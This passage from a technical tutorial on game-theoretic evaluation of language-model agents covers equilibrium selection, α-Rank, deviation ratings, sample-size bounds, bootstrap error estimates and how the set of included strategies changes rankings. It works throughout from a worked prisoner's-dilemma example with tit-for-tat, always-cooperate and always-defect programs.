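*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard, the *limiting logit equilibrium*. The calculation starts with players who choose completely at random and gradually makes them more sensitive to payoffs. At each stage, a strategy's probability is proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where *u* is what the strategy earns at that stage and τ measures how noisy the choices are. The equilibrium is the point the players approach as τ falls to zero, and almost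 every game has exactly one. Liu and colleagues applied a version of this to a three-player game in which two players choose language models and the third chooses the prompt on which to compare them. They found that the equilibrium this method selected was risk-dominant, like hunting hare in the stag hunt, among 128 mixed equilibria of that game.

For R, A and H, the logit path also ends at 5/9 and 4/9. This agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring about the choice of a cooperative equilibrium, but the regrets are least informative at this mix.

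The best reason to have a standard rule is that it limits the analyst's freedom. Without one, the published equilibrium may be the first that the software found, or the one that best suits the analyst's argument. Teams that follow the same rule can at least compare their results. But the rule is only a convention for measurement, and agents playing the game have no particular reason to follow it.

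If the table is small, the analyst can report every equilibrium. For the three programs, R's regret is never more than 0.1 at any equilibrium, while A's can be as high as 1 and H's as high as 1.6. R is therefore a good choice whichever equilibrium applies. Whether the population cooperates does depend on the equilibrium, so the analyst should report that the payoff is either 3 or about 1. Larger tables can have too many equilibria to list. A reasonable compromise is to report the standard equilibrium together with the range of results at others that the software finds from different starting points.

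### Letting successful agents spread

An analyst can also set a population in motion and see where it ends up. Under *replicator dynamics*, each strategy's share of a very large population grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average. If $x_i$ is the share of strategy *i*, $f_i$ its expected payoff against the current population and $\bar f$ the population's average payoff, then

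$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Suppose the three programs start with equal shares. H earns the most at first and grows to about 40% of the population, while A shrinks. As A becomes scarcer, H earns less and R overtakes it. H then dies out, leaving about 84% R and 16% A, all of them cooperating. The uniform average reflects only the start of this process, when H earns the most.

Other starting points give different results. If 90% of the population plays H and 10% plays R, R takes over, because it needs just over 1/17 of the population to earn more than H. But if R and A each start with 5% instead, H takes over completely. Both populations start with the same number of agents willing to cooperate with a cooperator, but in the second, the A players cooperate unconditionally, which raises the defectors' earnings for long enough to keep R below its threshold.

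Replicator dynamics therefore replaces the choice of an equilibrium with the choice of a starting population, which may be easier to justify if the analyst knows which agents people use now. However, a strategy that starts with a share of zero can never appear, and in some games the shares cycle forever or move chaotically. The method also assumes that agents spread because they earn more, but a company might choose a language model because it is cheap or came with other software.

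Biologists use a stricter test than equilibrium. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if a small group playing any other strategy in a population that uses it would die out. H is evolutionarily stable because it earns 1 against itself, while R earns 0.9 against it and A earns 0. R is an equilibrium but isn't evolutionarily stable, because A and R both earn 3 against either of the two. A can therefore spread by chance through a population of R, and if its share passes 4/9, H can invade. H, which always defects, is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in the table, yet the population that started with equal shares ended in full cooperation.

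### Imitation in small populations and α-Rank

Chance matters more in a finite population, and biologists usually model it through imitation. From time to time one member compares its payoff with that of another and may copy the other's strategy. Under the *Fermi rule*, named after a formula in physics, a member earning $f_\tau$ copies one earning $f_\sigma$ with probability

$$P(\tau \to \sigma) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(f_\tau - f_\sigma)}}$$

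The parameter α, the strength of selection, sets how much payoffs affect imitation. At α = 0, the member copies half the time regardless of payoffs. If the other member earns 0.5 more, it copies with probability 62% at α = 1 and 99% at α = 10. Members still occasionally copy worse strategies, so a strategy can spread by luck.

Suppose now that one member of a population of *m* switches to a new strategy, a *mutation*. If mutations are very rare, the new strategy either disappears or takes over the whole population before the next one arrives. Its chance of taking over is its *fixation probability*. When the new strategy earns Δ more than the old one throughout, this is

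$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

and when the two earn the same it is 1/*m*. A fixation probability above 1/*m* means that selection favours the newcomer. In most games Δ changes as the new strategy spreads, and the analyst has to add up the odds of gaining or losing a member at each step.

*α-Rank* builds a ranking from these probabilities. Each state of the model is a population in which everybody uses the same agent. With *n* agents, the chance of moving from one state to another after a mutation is the fixation probability divided by *n* − 1, because the mutant is equally likely to be any of the other agents. An agent's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it. The analyst repeats the calculation with increasing values of α until the ranking stops changing. The method always produces a single answer, and it is practical for tables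 too large to search for equilibria.

The single-population version in the paper takes each agent's payoff only from its matches against the other agent, so it doesn't count the 3 that R earns against its own copies. H earns 1.4 against R, while R earns 0.9 against H. In a population of 50 with α = 1, a single H then has a 39% chance of displacing R, and a single R has about one chance in a hundred billion of displacing H. H displaces A even more easily, so H ends up with nearly all the weight.

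This omission is harmless when the agents are chess programs, because copies of the same program come out even on average. In a game about cooperation, it leaves out most of the benefit of cooperating. Basing payoffs on the whole population, an alternative that *α-Rank* mentions, reverses the result. The first R to appear among 49 H players still earns slightly less than they do, but once there are five R players, they earn more than the H players because they cooperate with one another. A single R now has a 7.6% chance of taking over, well above the 2% it would have by luck alone. Over the long run, the population spends 78% of its time using R, 20% using H and 2% using A. A can still replace R by chance, which lets H invade, but R eventually returns.

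The general version of α-Rank has a separate population for each player and does use R's payoff against R, but for large α it still gives all the weight to mutual defection. A can replace R by chance in either population, and H can then exploit A. Once both populations play H, neither gains by changing alone. Evolutionary analyses of the same table can therefore give opposite results, so a reader needs to know how the researchers calculated payoffs, how large the population was and how strong selection was.

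### Rating agents without choosing an equilibrium

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid the choice between equilibria by using a looser kind, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of strategies from a known probability distribution and assigns one to each player. Before the draw, each player may either agree to follow the assignment or commit to one strategy of its own. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if nobody expects to gain by committing. A strategy's *deviation gain* is what a player would gain on average by committing to it:

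$$\delta(s) = \sum_{(i,j)} p(i,j)\,[\,u(s,j) - u(i,j)\,]$$

where *p*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the mediator assigns *i* to this player and *j* to the partner. The ratings come from a series of linear optimisation problems:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Give that gain as a rating to the strategies that prevent it from going any lower, and fix their ratings.
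3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until each has a rating.

The ratings are unique even if several distributions produce them, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between distributions. Adding a duplicate of an agent doesn't change the ratings. No rating is above zero, and a rating closer to zero is better.

R and H both get −0.33 and A gets −0.60, so tit-for-tat ties with always defecting. This follows from the distribution behind the ratings, in which the mediator assigns R to both players about 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, one player, chosen with equal probability, has to cooperate while the other defects. The players accept this because they earn 2.70 on average, whereas committing in advance to R or H would give them only 2.37. Two companies that deploy negotiating agents have no such mediator. Deviation ratings remove one arbitrary choice, but they rest on an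 assumption about the partners that may be no more realistic than the equilibria they replace.

Ties at the top are common with this method. When Marris and colleagues rated language models by their results on 18 benchmark tasks, four models shared first place because each was better than the others at something. They consider this a strength, since ranking the four would require a further assumption about which tasks matter. A developer who has to choose between R and H would probably want more guidance than a tie provides.

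A further property of these ratings matters a great deal for measuring cooperation. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings don't change if somebody adds a fixed amount to everything a player can earn against a particular partner strategy. Take the one-round prisoner's dilemma and subtract 4 from whatever a player earns when the partner cooperates:

| Row player's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
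|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now worse for both players than mutual defection, so the game is no longer a dilemma. But defecting still earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. The deviation ratings, the equilibria, the regrets, the order by uniform average and the path of the replicator dynamics depend only on comparisons between what a player could earn against the same partners, so they all stay the same.

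These rankings can help a company decide which agent would earn it the most. They can't show how much an agent benefits others, because they compare rows and that information is in the agent's column. The column averages show that partners earn 3.67 a round against A, 2.47 against R and 0.63 against H, the defector that ranked first by uniform average.

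## Sampling error and how many matches are enough

One match is enough to fill in each entry of the table for R, A and H, but with language models an average over matches is only an estimate. Suppose that three language models earn the payoffs in the table on average, but that the payoff per round in any one match has a standard deviation of 0.5. (The exceptions are matches between A and H, where averages of 0 and 5 leave no room for variation.)

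### How noise changes the equilibria

Everyone playing H is an equilibrium only because H earns 1 against H while R earns 0.9. With *K* matches per entry, the estimated difference between the two payoffs has a standard error of 0.5√(2/*K*). With 20 matches this is 0.158, larger than the true difference of 0.1, and the two estimates come out in the wrong order about 26% of the time. With 200 matches the standard error falls to 0.05 and the order is wrong about 2% of the time. With three matches, the number of repetitions Tewolde and colleagues ran, the order would be wrong 40% of the time.

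An analyst who gets the order wrong misses two equilibria, the one where everyone plays H and the one that mixes H with a little R. The estimated game has only cooperative equilibria, so the analyst would conclude that these agents can't get stuck in mutual defection.

More matches solve that problem, but they don't help with ties. The cooperative equilibria in the table depend on R and A both earning exactly 3 against R and exactly 3 against A, but estimated payoffs almost never tie. If A averages 3.001 against R while R averages 3.000, everyone playing R is no longer an equilibrium of the estimated game. A comes out ahead in this way half the time, however many matches the analyst runs.

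The effect on the maximum-entropy equilibrium is worse. If the errors in the entries are independent and similar in size, about 40% of the time the maximum-entropy equilibrium switches from full cooperation, with a payoff of 3 a round, to the mix of 1/17 R and 16/17 H, with a payoff of 1.02. About half the time, the estimated game also has a false equilibrium in which all three programs coexist. These proportions stay roughly the same even with a million matches. Ties like this also occur outside this example, since any two agents that never defect first get the same payoff against each other as against themselves.

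False equilibria also occur in less contrived games. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games with three bidders and three bidding strategies, and checked all 27 combinations of strategies in each. With 100 samples per combination, many combinations appeared to be approximate equilibria but were not equilibria of the true game. The number of false equilibria fell steadily as they increased the samples to 1,000.

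### A guarantee for approximate equilibria

The usual remedy is to stop asking for exact equilibria. Suppose that every entry in the estimated table is within ε of its true value. Then every equilibrium of the true game has a regret of at most 2ε in the estimated game, and everything with a regret of at most 2ε in the estimated game has a regret of at most 4ε in the true one. If $E_\gamma(\Gamma)$ is the set of strategy combinations with regret at most γ in the true game Γ, and $\hat\Gamma$ is the estimated game, then

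$$E_0(\Gamma) \subseteq E_{2\varepsilon}(\hat\Gamma) \subseteq E_{4\varepsilon}(\Gamma)$$

*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) gives the full proof, which is short. A player's regret is the payoff from their best response minus the payoff from the strategy they actually play. The payoff from a mixed strategy is a weighted average of table entries, so if every entry is within ε of its true value, the payoff is too. At worst, the estimated table overstates the best response's payoff by ε and understates the player's own by ε, which makes the regret too high by 2ε. An equilibrium of the true game has zero regret there, so it has at most 2ε in the estimated game. The same argument in reverse shows that a strategy profile with regret of at most 2ε in the estimated game has at most 4ε in the true game.

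With ε = 0.05 for R, A and H, the analyst lists every population with an estimated regret of up to 0.1. The list always includes all the cooperative equilibria and the population where everyone plays H, however the ties break. But it also includes populations that aren't equilibria. For example, a population with one R player for every five H players could be on the list, although its true regret is about 0.15.

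Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, extend this to other quantities. If every entry is within ε of its true value, then so are the players' average payoff at any given combination of strategies and the lowest payoff an agent could get with any partner. But quantities that depend on which equilibria exist can jump when payoffs change slightly. Their example is the price of anarchy, which compares the best total payoff the players could achieve with what they get at equilibrium. They point out that no method of estimating it is guaranteed to converge on the right answer, even with unlimited data. The payoff at the maximum-entropy equilibrium of R, A and H has the same problem. It is therefore much safer to use a noisy table to estimate how much an agent would gain by switching than to estimate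 how cooperative the equilibrium is.

### How many matches the guarantee needs

To use the guarantee, the analyst needs enough matches to be confident that every entry is within ε. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a number that depends only on the range of possible payoffs. If payoffs lie in a range of width *c*, the average of *K* independent matches misses the true value by more than ε with probability at most $2e^{-2K\varepsilon^2/c^2}$. To be right about all *n* entries at once with probability 1 − δ, the analyst allows each entry a failure probability of δ/*n*. Solving for *K* gives

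$$K \ge \frac{c^2 \ln(2n/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The three programs have nine entries and a range of 5. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to 25 × ln(360)/0.005, or about 29,400 matches per entry. Halving ε would quadruple that number. Adding agents increases it much less, because *n* appears only inside the logarithm. A table of 17 agents would need about 46,800 matches per entry, though it has 289 entries to fill.

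Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the worst case, in which half the matches pay 0 and half pay 5. *Bennett's inequality* also uses the variance σ², and guarantees the same accuracy when

$$K \ge 2\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\left(\frac{c}{3\varepsilon} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5, this is about 1,570 matches. In practice the analyst has to estimate the variance from the same matches, and the version Cousins and colleagues derive for this case requires at most about 4,400.

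| Method | What the analyst must know | Matches per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | The range of payoffs | 29,400 |
| Bennett, estimated variance | The range of payoffs | 4,400 |
| Bennett, known variance | The range and the variance | 1,570 |
| Normal approximation | The variance, and that averages follow a bell curve | 770 |

With six pairings and 20 queries per match, the Hoeffding figure requires about 3.5 million queries to a language model. The normal approximation reduces this to about 92,000 and is probably adequate unless rare extreme payoffs are a serious concern. These figures are consistent with the earlier finding that 200 matches settle the order of R and H about 98% of the time, because that finding concerned a single comparison, while the guarantee covers every entry at once.

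An analyst who cares about only one conclusion can plan around the smallest gap it depends on. The finding that H exploits A depends on a gap of 2, between the 5 that H earns from A and the 3 that A earns from its own copies, and 20 matches are plenty for that. In a hundred-round game, R and H differ by only 0.01 in what they earn against H. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.5, the analyst would need 20,000 matches per entry to get the same 2% error. Running that many would seldom be worth the money, since an agent that chose wrongly would lose only 0.01 a round.

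*Progressive sampling with pruning* avoids giving every entry the same number of matches. It works as follows:

1. Play a first batch of matches for every entry.
2. Use the observed variance to calculate how far each entry could be from its true value.
3. Stop sampling the entries that no longer need it.
4. Increase the total number of matches for the rest by a fixed proportion, and repeat from step 2.

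The analyst must divide the permitted failure probability between the rounds, since each round is another chance to be wrong. In step 3, Cousins and colleagues drop an entry when its estimate is accurate enough. This saves many matches when most entries vary little and a few vary greatly, but almost none when all of them vary as much as they can. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues instead drop combinations that almost certainly aren't equilibria. Wellman and colleagues compared the two rules in auction games and found that dropping combinations became relatively more useful as they required greater accuracy.

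The second rule has a drawback for anyone measuring cooperation. It would soon stop sampling A's payoff against H, because A does so badly there that the pairing can't be part of an equilibrium. But that payoff shows how far A can be exploited, and a developer may want to know it precisely.

### Resampling the matches

These sample sizes are conservative because the inequalities have to hold for any distribution of payoffs. Wellman and colleagues give the example of a small auction game with two bidders, two bidding strategies and 20 samples per combination. Bennett's inequality shows only that the estimated payoffs are probably within 5.63 of the true ones, which is too loose to be much use. But the equilibrium they found in the estimated game had a true regret of 0.01.

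The *bootstrap* uses the variation among the recorded matches to judge how much the results would change if somebody ran the experiment again. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, adapted it to regret:

1. Find an equilibrium of the estimated game and hold it fixed.
2. For an entry with *K* recorded matches, draw *K* of them at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Do this for every entry.
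3. Average the draws to make a new payoff table.
4. Calculate the regret of the fixed equilibrium in the new table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and take the 95th percentile of the regrets as an upper bound.

The equilibrium must stay fixed across the resampled tables. An equilibrium has zero regret in the table it was computed from, so an analyst who computed a new one for each resampled table would get zero regret every time.

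In the auction example, 50 resampled tables gave an average regret of 0.24 and a 95th percentile of 0.72. That is still well above the true value, but much more informative than 5.63. Fifty tables are rather few for estimating the 95th percentile, which then depends on the two or three largest values.

Wiedenbeck and colleagues had no proof that the bound would be right 95% of the time, so they tested it on thousands of random games whose true payoffs they knew. In one set of very noisy four-player games with ten samples per entry, the true regret fell below the bound for 92% of pure-strategy equilibria and 95% of mixed-strategy ones. On a payoff scale of 0 to 100, the bound for the pure equilibria was 34 points with ten samples per entry and 1.5 points with a hundred. An equilibrium computed from ten noisy samples per entry may therefore be far from an equilibrium of the real game.

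Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that the bootstrap can be too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or include outliers. If an agent betrays its partner in 1% of matches, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 20 matches includes no betrayals, and resampling those matches cannot produce one. This is a serious weakness for measuring cooperation, because rare betrayals may be what a developer is worried about. The bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of matches, since three matches can be resampled in only ten distinct ways.

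Equilibria are harder to bootstrap than regret. A small change in payoffs only slightly changes the regret of a fixed combination of strategies, but it may move the maximum-entropy equilibrium of R, A and H from full cooperation to near-total defection. Some resampled tables would then give a payoff near 3 and others a payoff near 1, and the average would not match any equilibrium. It is better to report how often each kind of equilibrium appears, along with the regret of each equilibrium when held fixed across the tables.

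Even the estimate of regret is slightly biased, because regret can't be negative. At the equilibrium where everyone plays H, H's true regret is zero. Samples of 20 matches would give an average estimate of about 0.025, because errors in one direction raise the estimate and errors in the other leave it at zero.

### The spread of the results and the error of their mean

Bootstrap results are easy to misreport. The relevant uncertainty is the standard deviation of the resampled values, which estimates how much the result would change if the analyst ran the matches again. For example, with 20 matches per entry, the resampled differences between H's and R's payoffs against H typically have a standard deviation of about 0.16.

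The analyst might instead mistakenly report the standard error of the mean of the resampled differences, which is the spread divided by the square root of the number of resamples. This is 0.005 with 1,000 resamples and 0.00016 with a million. More resamples shrink it without adding any information about the agents, because they are all drawn from the same 20 matches. Publishing the difference as 0.1 ± 0.005 would make the result look settled, even though 20 matches give the wrong answer a quarter of the time. A reader can usually detect the mistake by asking whether more resamples would narrow the error bars.

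### Deciding when to stop

Researchers often add matches in batches and stop when the results look settled. Wiedenbeck and colleagues compared three rules for deciding when to stop. In their noisiest random games, stopping when the equilibria no longer changed took 79 samples per entry on average and gave equilibria with a mean regret of 2.6. Stopping when the bootstrap bound on regret fell below 0.5 took 94 samples and gave a mean regret of 0.9. The third rule, which required a small standard error for every payoff, ran to the limit of 1,000 samples and gave a mean regret of 0.5.

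The bootstrap rule seems to offer the best trade-off of the three, but its mean regret was still above the target of 0.5. In those games the true regret fell below the 95% bound only 90% of the time. Repeated checking may explain some of this shortfall, because it gives the analyst more chances to stop on a lucky sample. Wiedenbeck and colleagues recommend collecting extra observations when payoffs are particularly noisy. Another precaution is to run a fresh set of matches after stopping and calculate the regret from those alone.

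### What counts as one observation

All these methods assume that the analyst knows how many independent observations there are, and with language models it is easy to count too many. Suppose a model decides at the start of each ten-round match whether to cooperate or defect in every round, and chooses cooperation half the time. If the analyst treats the 200 decisions in twenty matches as independent, the standard error of the cooperation rate is 3.5 percentage points. But the model made only 20 independent choices, so the correct figure is 11 points.

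Errors of this size occur in ordinary evaluations of language models. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites evidence that standard errors can more than triple once they allow for repeated sampling of the same test item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which means the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

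For a payoff table, the remedy is to resample whole matches, not single rounds. The two players' payoffs from a match must also stay together, because one player's gain may be the other's loss. Wiedenbeck and colleagues do this by drawing a match at random and using every payoff recorded in it. A self-play match produces two payoffs but still counts as one observation.

Prompts create larger clusters. Suppose that rewording the prompt shifts a model's average payoff with a standard deviation of 0.2, on top of the 0.5 between matches. With *J* wordings and *M* matches for each, the standard error is

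$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{J} + \frac{0.5^2}{JM}}$$

With 200 matches in total, five wordings with 40 matches each give a standard error of 0.096, while 40 wordings with five matches each give 0.047. With only five wordings, the error could not fall below 0.089, however many matches the analyst ran. Adding wordings is therefore usually better than repeating matches. If a developer has already fixed the prompt, wording is not a source of error and all 200 matches can use that prompt, but the result then applies only to that prompt.

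When several observations come from the same unit, the bootstrap should resample whole units. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a stress test of language models that act as safety judges, groups its results by test item for a similar reason.

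An agent's prompt affects its entire row and column in a payoff table. The analyst should therefore draw a set of prompts for each agent once per resampled table and use that set in every entry involving the agent. Li and Wellman treated training seeds this way and generated a million resampled tables. In the version of their negotiation game with a penalty for delay, one algorithm had an average payoff of 5.39, with a 95% interval of ±0.16. Each entry in its row summarised two million simulated negotiations, so almost all the uncertainty came from having only ten seeds for each algorithm, and more matches between the same agents would hardly have reduced it.

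### Models that change and the temperature setting

Companies that host language models can update them without changing the models' names. If an analyst tests one pairing in March and another in June, a difference between the two may reflect an update. Playing the pairings in random order spreads the effect of any change across the whole table. The analyst can also repeat one pairing at the start and end of the experiment to check for a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check, in which the researchers compare two samples from the same model. If they find a difference, something is wrong with the measurement.

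*Temperature* is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At a high temperature, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models, as *evalci* notes. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so repeated matches come out nearly identical. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that answers "cooperate" with probability 0.6 at its normal temperature will always cooperate at zero, so the results no longer describe how it normally plays. Two hundred identical matches also amount to only one observation. The right temperature is the one people will use when they deploy the agent.

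### Getting more information from each match

An analyst can often reduce the noise without running more matches. One way is to use the same random scenarios for every pairing. In Deal or No Deal, for instance, every pair of agents could divide the same pools of goods with the same private values. Some scenarios are generous and others aren't, but this affects all the pairs alike and largely cancels when the analyst compares them. If two payoffs each have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference in one scenario is

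$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

If scenarios differ, and the gap is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.5 as before, a correlation of 0.8 would cut the chance of getting the order wrong with 20 matches from 26% to 8%. The Hoeffding guarantee still holds, because it doesn't require the errors in different entries to be independent. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues give the example of a game in which everyone's payoffs depend on the weather, and only the weather samples need to be independent. When entries share scenarios, the bootstrap must draw whole scenarios and use the same draw for every entry in the table.

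Shared scenarios help less in the plain prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are the same in every match. The analyst can use the same prompt wordings for every pairing, but most of the remaining noise comes from variation in what the models write.

Where pairings have already faced different scenarios, *control variates* can correct for luck afterwards. The analyst needs some measure *x* of how favourable a scenario was, and has to know its true average μ. The corrected estimate is

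$$\hat u_{\text{corrected}} = \bar v - \beta(\bar x - \mu)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average payoff in the sample, $\bar x$ is the average of *x* in the sample, and β is the amount by which payoffs typically rise when *x* rises by one unit. If an agent happened to get generous scenarios, the formula lowers its score. The best choice of β multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between payoffs and *x*.

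Wellman and co-authors used this method in a 2005 study of the supply-chain trading competition, where one simulated game took seven hours of computing time. Customer demand varied greatly between games and strongly affected profits. Correcting for demand reduced the number of simulations needed by up to half. In Deal or No Deal, the natural choice for *x* would be the largest total value the two players could obtain from the pool, since the analyst can calculate its average over the whole database.

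Some noise can be removed completely. In a one-shot game where the model answers with a single word, the analyst can read the model's probabilities for "cooperate" and "defect" and calculate the expected payoff directly. Miller recommends this where the probabilities are available. The method doesn't work for a model that reasons at length before it answers, because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning, which differs from one run to the next.

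## Choosing which strategies to include

More matches make the entries in a payoff table more accurate but provide no information about agents outside the table. As Wellman and colleagues point out, every result holds only relative to the strategies the analyst included. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a program has two choices after each of the 1,023 possible histories, so there are 2^1023 (about 10^308) deterministic programs. The running example includes three: R (tit-for-tat), A (always cooperates) and H (always defects).

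Leaving out any one of the three changes the results, even if the analyst knows every payoff exactly:

| Programs in the table | Highest uniform average | Payoffs at the equilibria | Payoff at the maximum-entropy equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, A, H | H | 3, 1.02 and 1 | 3 |
| A, H | H | 1 | 1 |
| R, A | Tie | 3 | 3 |
| R, H | R | 3, 1.02 and 1 | 1.02 |

Without R, the only equilibrium is everyone playing H. If H is left out instead, R and A cooperate in every match and earn 3, so every mix of them is an equilibrium. That table would give a developer no reason to prefer R to A, because it doesn't show that A earns zero against a defector.

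Removing A leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged, but H loses the partner it exploited and falls behind R in the uniform average. The maximum-entropy equilibrium also moves from full cooperation to the mix of 1/17 R and 16/17 H. This happens because R is the only remaining program that can sustain full cooperation, so a fully cooperative population contains only R and has zero entropy.

### A program that defects in the last round

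Adding a strategy can distort a conclusion as much as removing one. Program E plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth. Against R or A, it earns 3 in each of the first nine rounds and 5 in the last, for an average of 3.2, while its partner averages 2.7. Two copies of E cooperate for nine rounds and then both defect, averaging 2.8 each. Against H, E does exactly what R does.

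| Row program's payoff | Against R | Against A | Against H | Against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| **A** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| **H** | 1.4 | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| **E** | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

In any population of R and A, a player who switches to E gains 0.2, so none of the fully cooperative equilibria remains. Everyone playing E is a new equilibrium, with a payoff of 2.8, and everyone playing H is still an equilibrium. The only mixed equilibrium is 1/15 E and 14/15 H, with a payoff of about 1.03, so it has the most entropy. An analyst who follows the maximum-entropy rule would therefore report full cooperation before adding E and almost none afterwards, even though players still cooperate 90% of the time at the equilibrium where everyone plays E.

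E depends on knowing which round is last, so nobody could write it if the rules didn't include the length of the game. The right set of strategies therefore depends on what players can learn from the rules.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

A *clone* is a strategy that duplicates another one already in the population. It adds no new behaviour, so ideally it would not affect the results. Both the uniform average and the maximum-entropy equilibrium fail this test:

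| Duplicated program | Uniform average of R | Of A | Of H | Maximum-entropy equilibrium, copies combined | Regret of H there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.00 | 2.47 | R 5/9, A 4/9 | 0 |
| R | 2.48 | 2.25 | 2.20 | R 2/3, A 1/3 | 0.4 |
| A | 2.48 | 2.25 | 3.10 | R 5/9, A 4/9 | 0 |
| H | 1.95 | 1.50 | 2.10 | R 1/17, H 16/17 | 0 |

Adding a second copy of R moves R to the top of the uniform-average ranking and H to the bottom, because H does badly against R and now meets it twice. The maximum-entropy equilibrium becomes an even split between R, its copy and A. This lowers A's share to 1/3, so H has fewer partners to exploit and its regret rises from 0 to 0.4.

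Duplicating H is worse. Splitting H's probability between two copies raises the entropy of the mix of R and H from 0.22 to 0.88, above the cooperative mix's 0.69. The mix of R and H is therefore selected instead, and the payoff at the selected equilibrium falls from 3 to 1.02, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

Liu and colleagues give a similar example in the game of chicken. With their payoffs, both drivers swerve 11 times in 12 in the maximum-entropy equilibrium. If both drivers get a second, identical way of going straight, that equilibrium then has the least entropy, and the maximum-entropy rule selects an equilibrium in which one driver always swerves and the other never does.

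Their remedy is a measure they call *affinity entropy*, which counts distinct strategies. It starts from how differently two strategies *s* and *t* do against the same partners:

$$D(s,t) = \text{average over partners } j \text{ of } [u(s,j) - u(t,j)]^2, \qquad K(s,t) = e^{-D(s,t)/(2\sigma)^2}$$

The similarity *K* is 1 for exact copies and close to 0 for strategies whose payoffs differ by much more than σ. In the version Liu and colleagues used, the affinity entropy of a mix *x* is

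$$1 - \sum_s \Big(\sum_t \frac{K(s,t)}{\lVert K_t \rVert}\, x_t\Big)^2$$

where ‖K_t‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in *t*'s column of *K*. For R, an exact copy R′, A and H, with σ small, this simplifies to 1 − (x_R + x_R′)² − x_A² − x_H². It is highest when the two copies of R have a third of the probability between them. Liu and colleagues use this mix, in place of an even split between all the named strategies, as the starting point of the path to the limiting logit equilibrium. The path then ends in the same place however many copies of R there are.

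They tested the method on a comparison of 17 language models by adding redundant prompts on which one leading model did badly. Adding 250 of these prompts moved that model well down a ranking by Elo, the rating system from chess, but even 500 did not change its equilibrium rank.

The deviation ratings of Marris and colleagues need no such correction, because they depend on what a player would gain by committing to one strategy instead of following a mediator's assignments. A player gains the same by committing to a copy of R as by committing to R, so the copy adds no constraint to the optimisation. The mediator can divide R's assignments between the copies, but this changes nobody's payoff. R and H therefore stay at −0.33 and A at −0.60 whichever program the analyst duplicates. For the same reason, adding a mixture of existing strategies doesn't change their ratings, and the mixture's own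 rating is the average of theirs, weighted as in the mixture.

Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers only exact copies, and estimated payoffs are never exactly equal. In their experiments σ² was one millionth, so a difference of 0.01 against every partner is enough to make two strategies count as unrelated. Their rankings did change only gradually when they added as many as 1,000 near-copies with payoff noise of at most 0.01. But with 20 matches per entry and a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimated payoffs from two runs of the same language model would typically differ by about 0.16. The analyst could increase σ to allow for this, but the method would then start to treat R and E as copies, since their payoffs never differ by more than 0.2. R and E behave identically in nine rounds out of ten, yet E ends every fully cooperative equilibrium. The measure also compares only payoffs, so it can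 treat a generous agent and a grudging one as copies if they earn the same.

Near-copies are common among language models because developers release several sizes and versions of each. When Liu and colleagues broke down the ratings of the three top-ranked models, each gained most from comparisons with other models in its own family. They suggest that developers choose which models to release partly by comparing them with their own earlier or smaller ones. A Gemini model judged the answers, so bias in its judgments may also have affected the ratings. If models generally gain most from comparisons within their own family, a developer could raise its best model's score just by having more of its models in the table.

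Two models from the same developer aren't necessarily near-copies, however. In the chicken experiment described earlier, the middle-sized Granite model dared in almost every round, while the smaller and larger ones never did. Comparing agents' behaviour is therefore a safer way to find near-copies than comparing their names.

### Where the strategies come from

The most obvious source of strategies is the agents people already use. Huynh and colleagues included one production model from each of five providers, choosing models that companies might deploy in large numbers. This limits near-copies and makes the results relevant to current use. But deployed models may behave too similarly to test one another. Four of the five contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and a table of such agents has the same defect as the table with only R and A.

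Since an agent includes its prompt, different prompts can produce more variety from the same models. But choosing prompts is difficult because there are countless possible ones.

Scripted strategies can fill gaps in the set of strategies with little effort. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners that always contributed nothing, always contributed a fair share, always contributed the maximum, or copied the group's average. Scripts don't change from year to year, so they are useful for comparing new models with old ones. But few people would deploy a program that always cooperates, and including one can distort a ranking, as A does in the running example.

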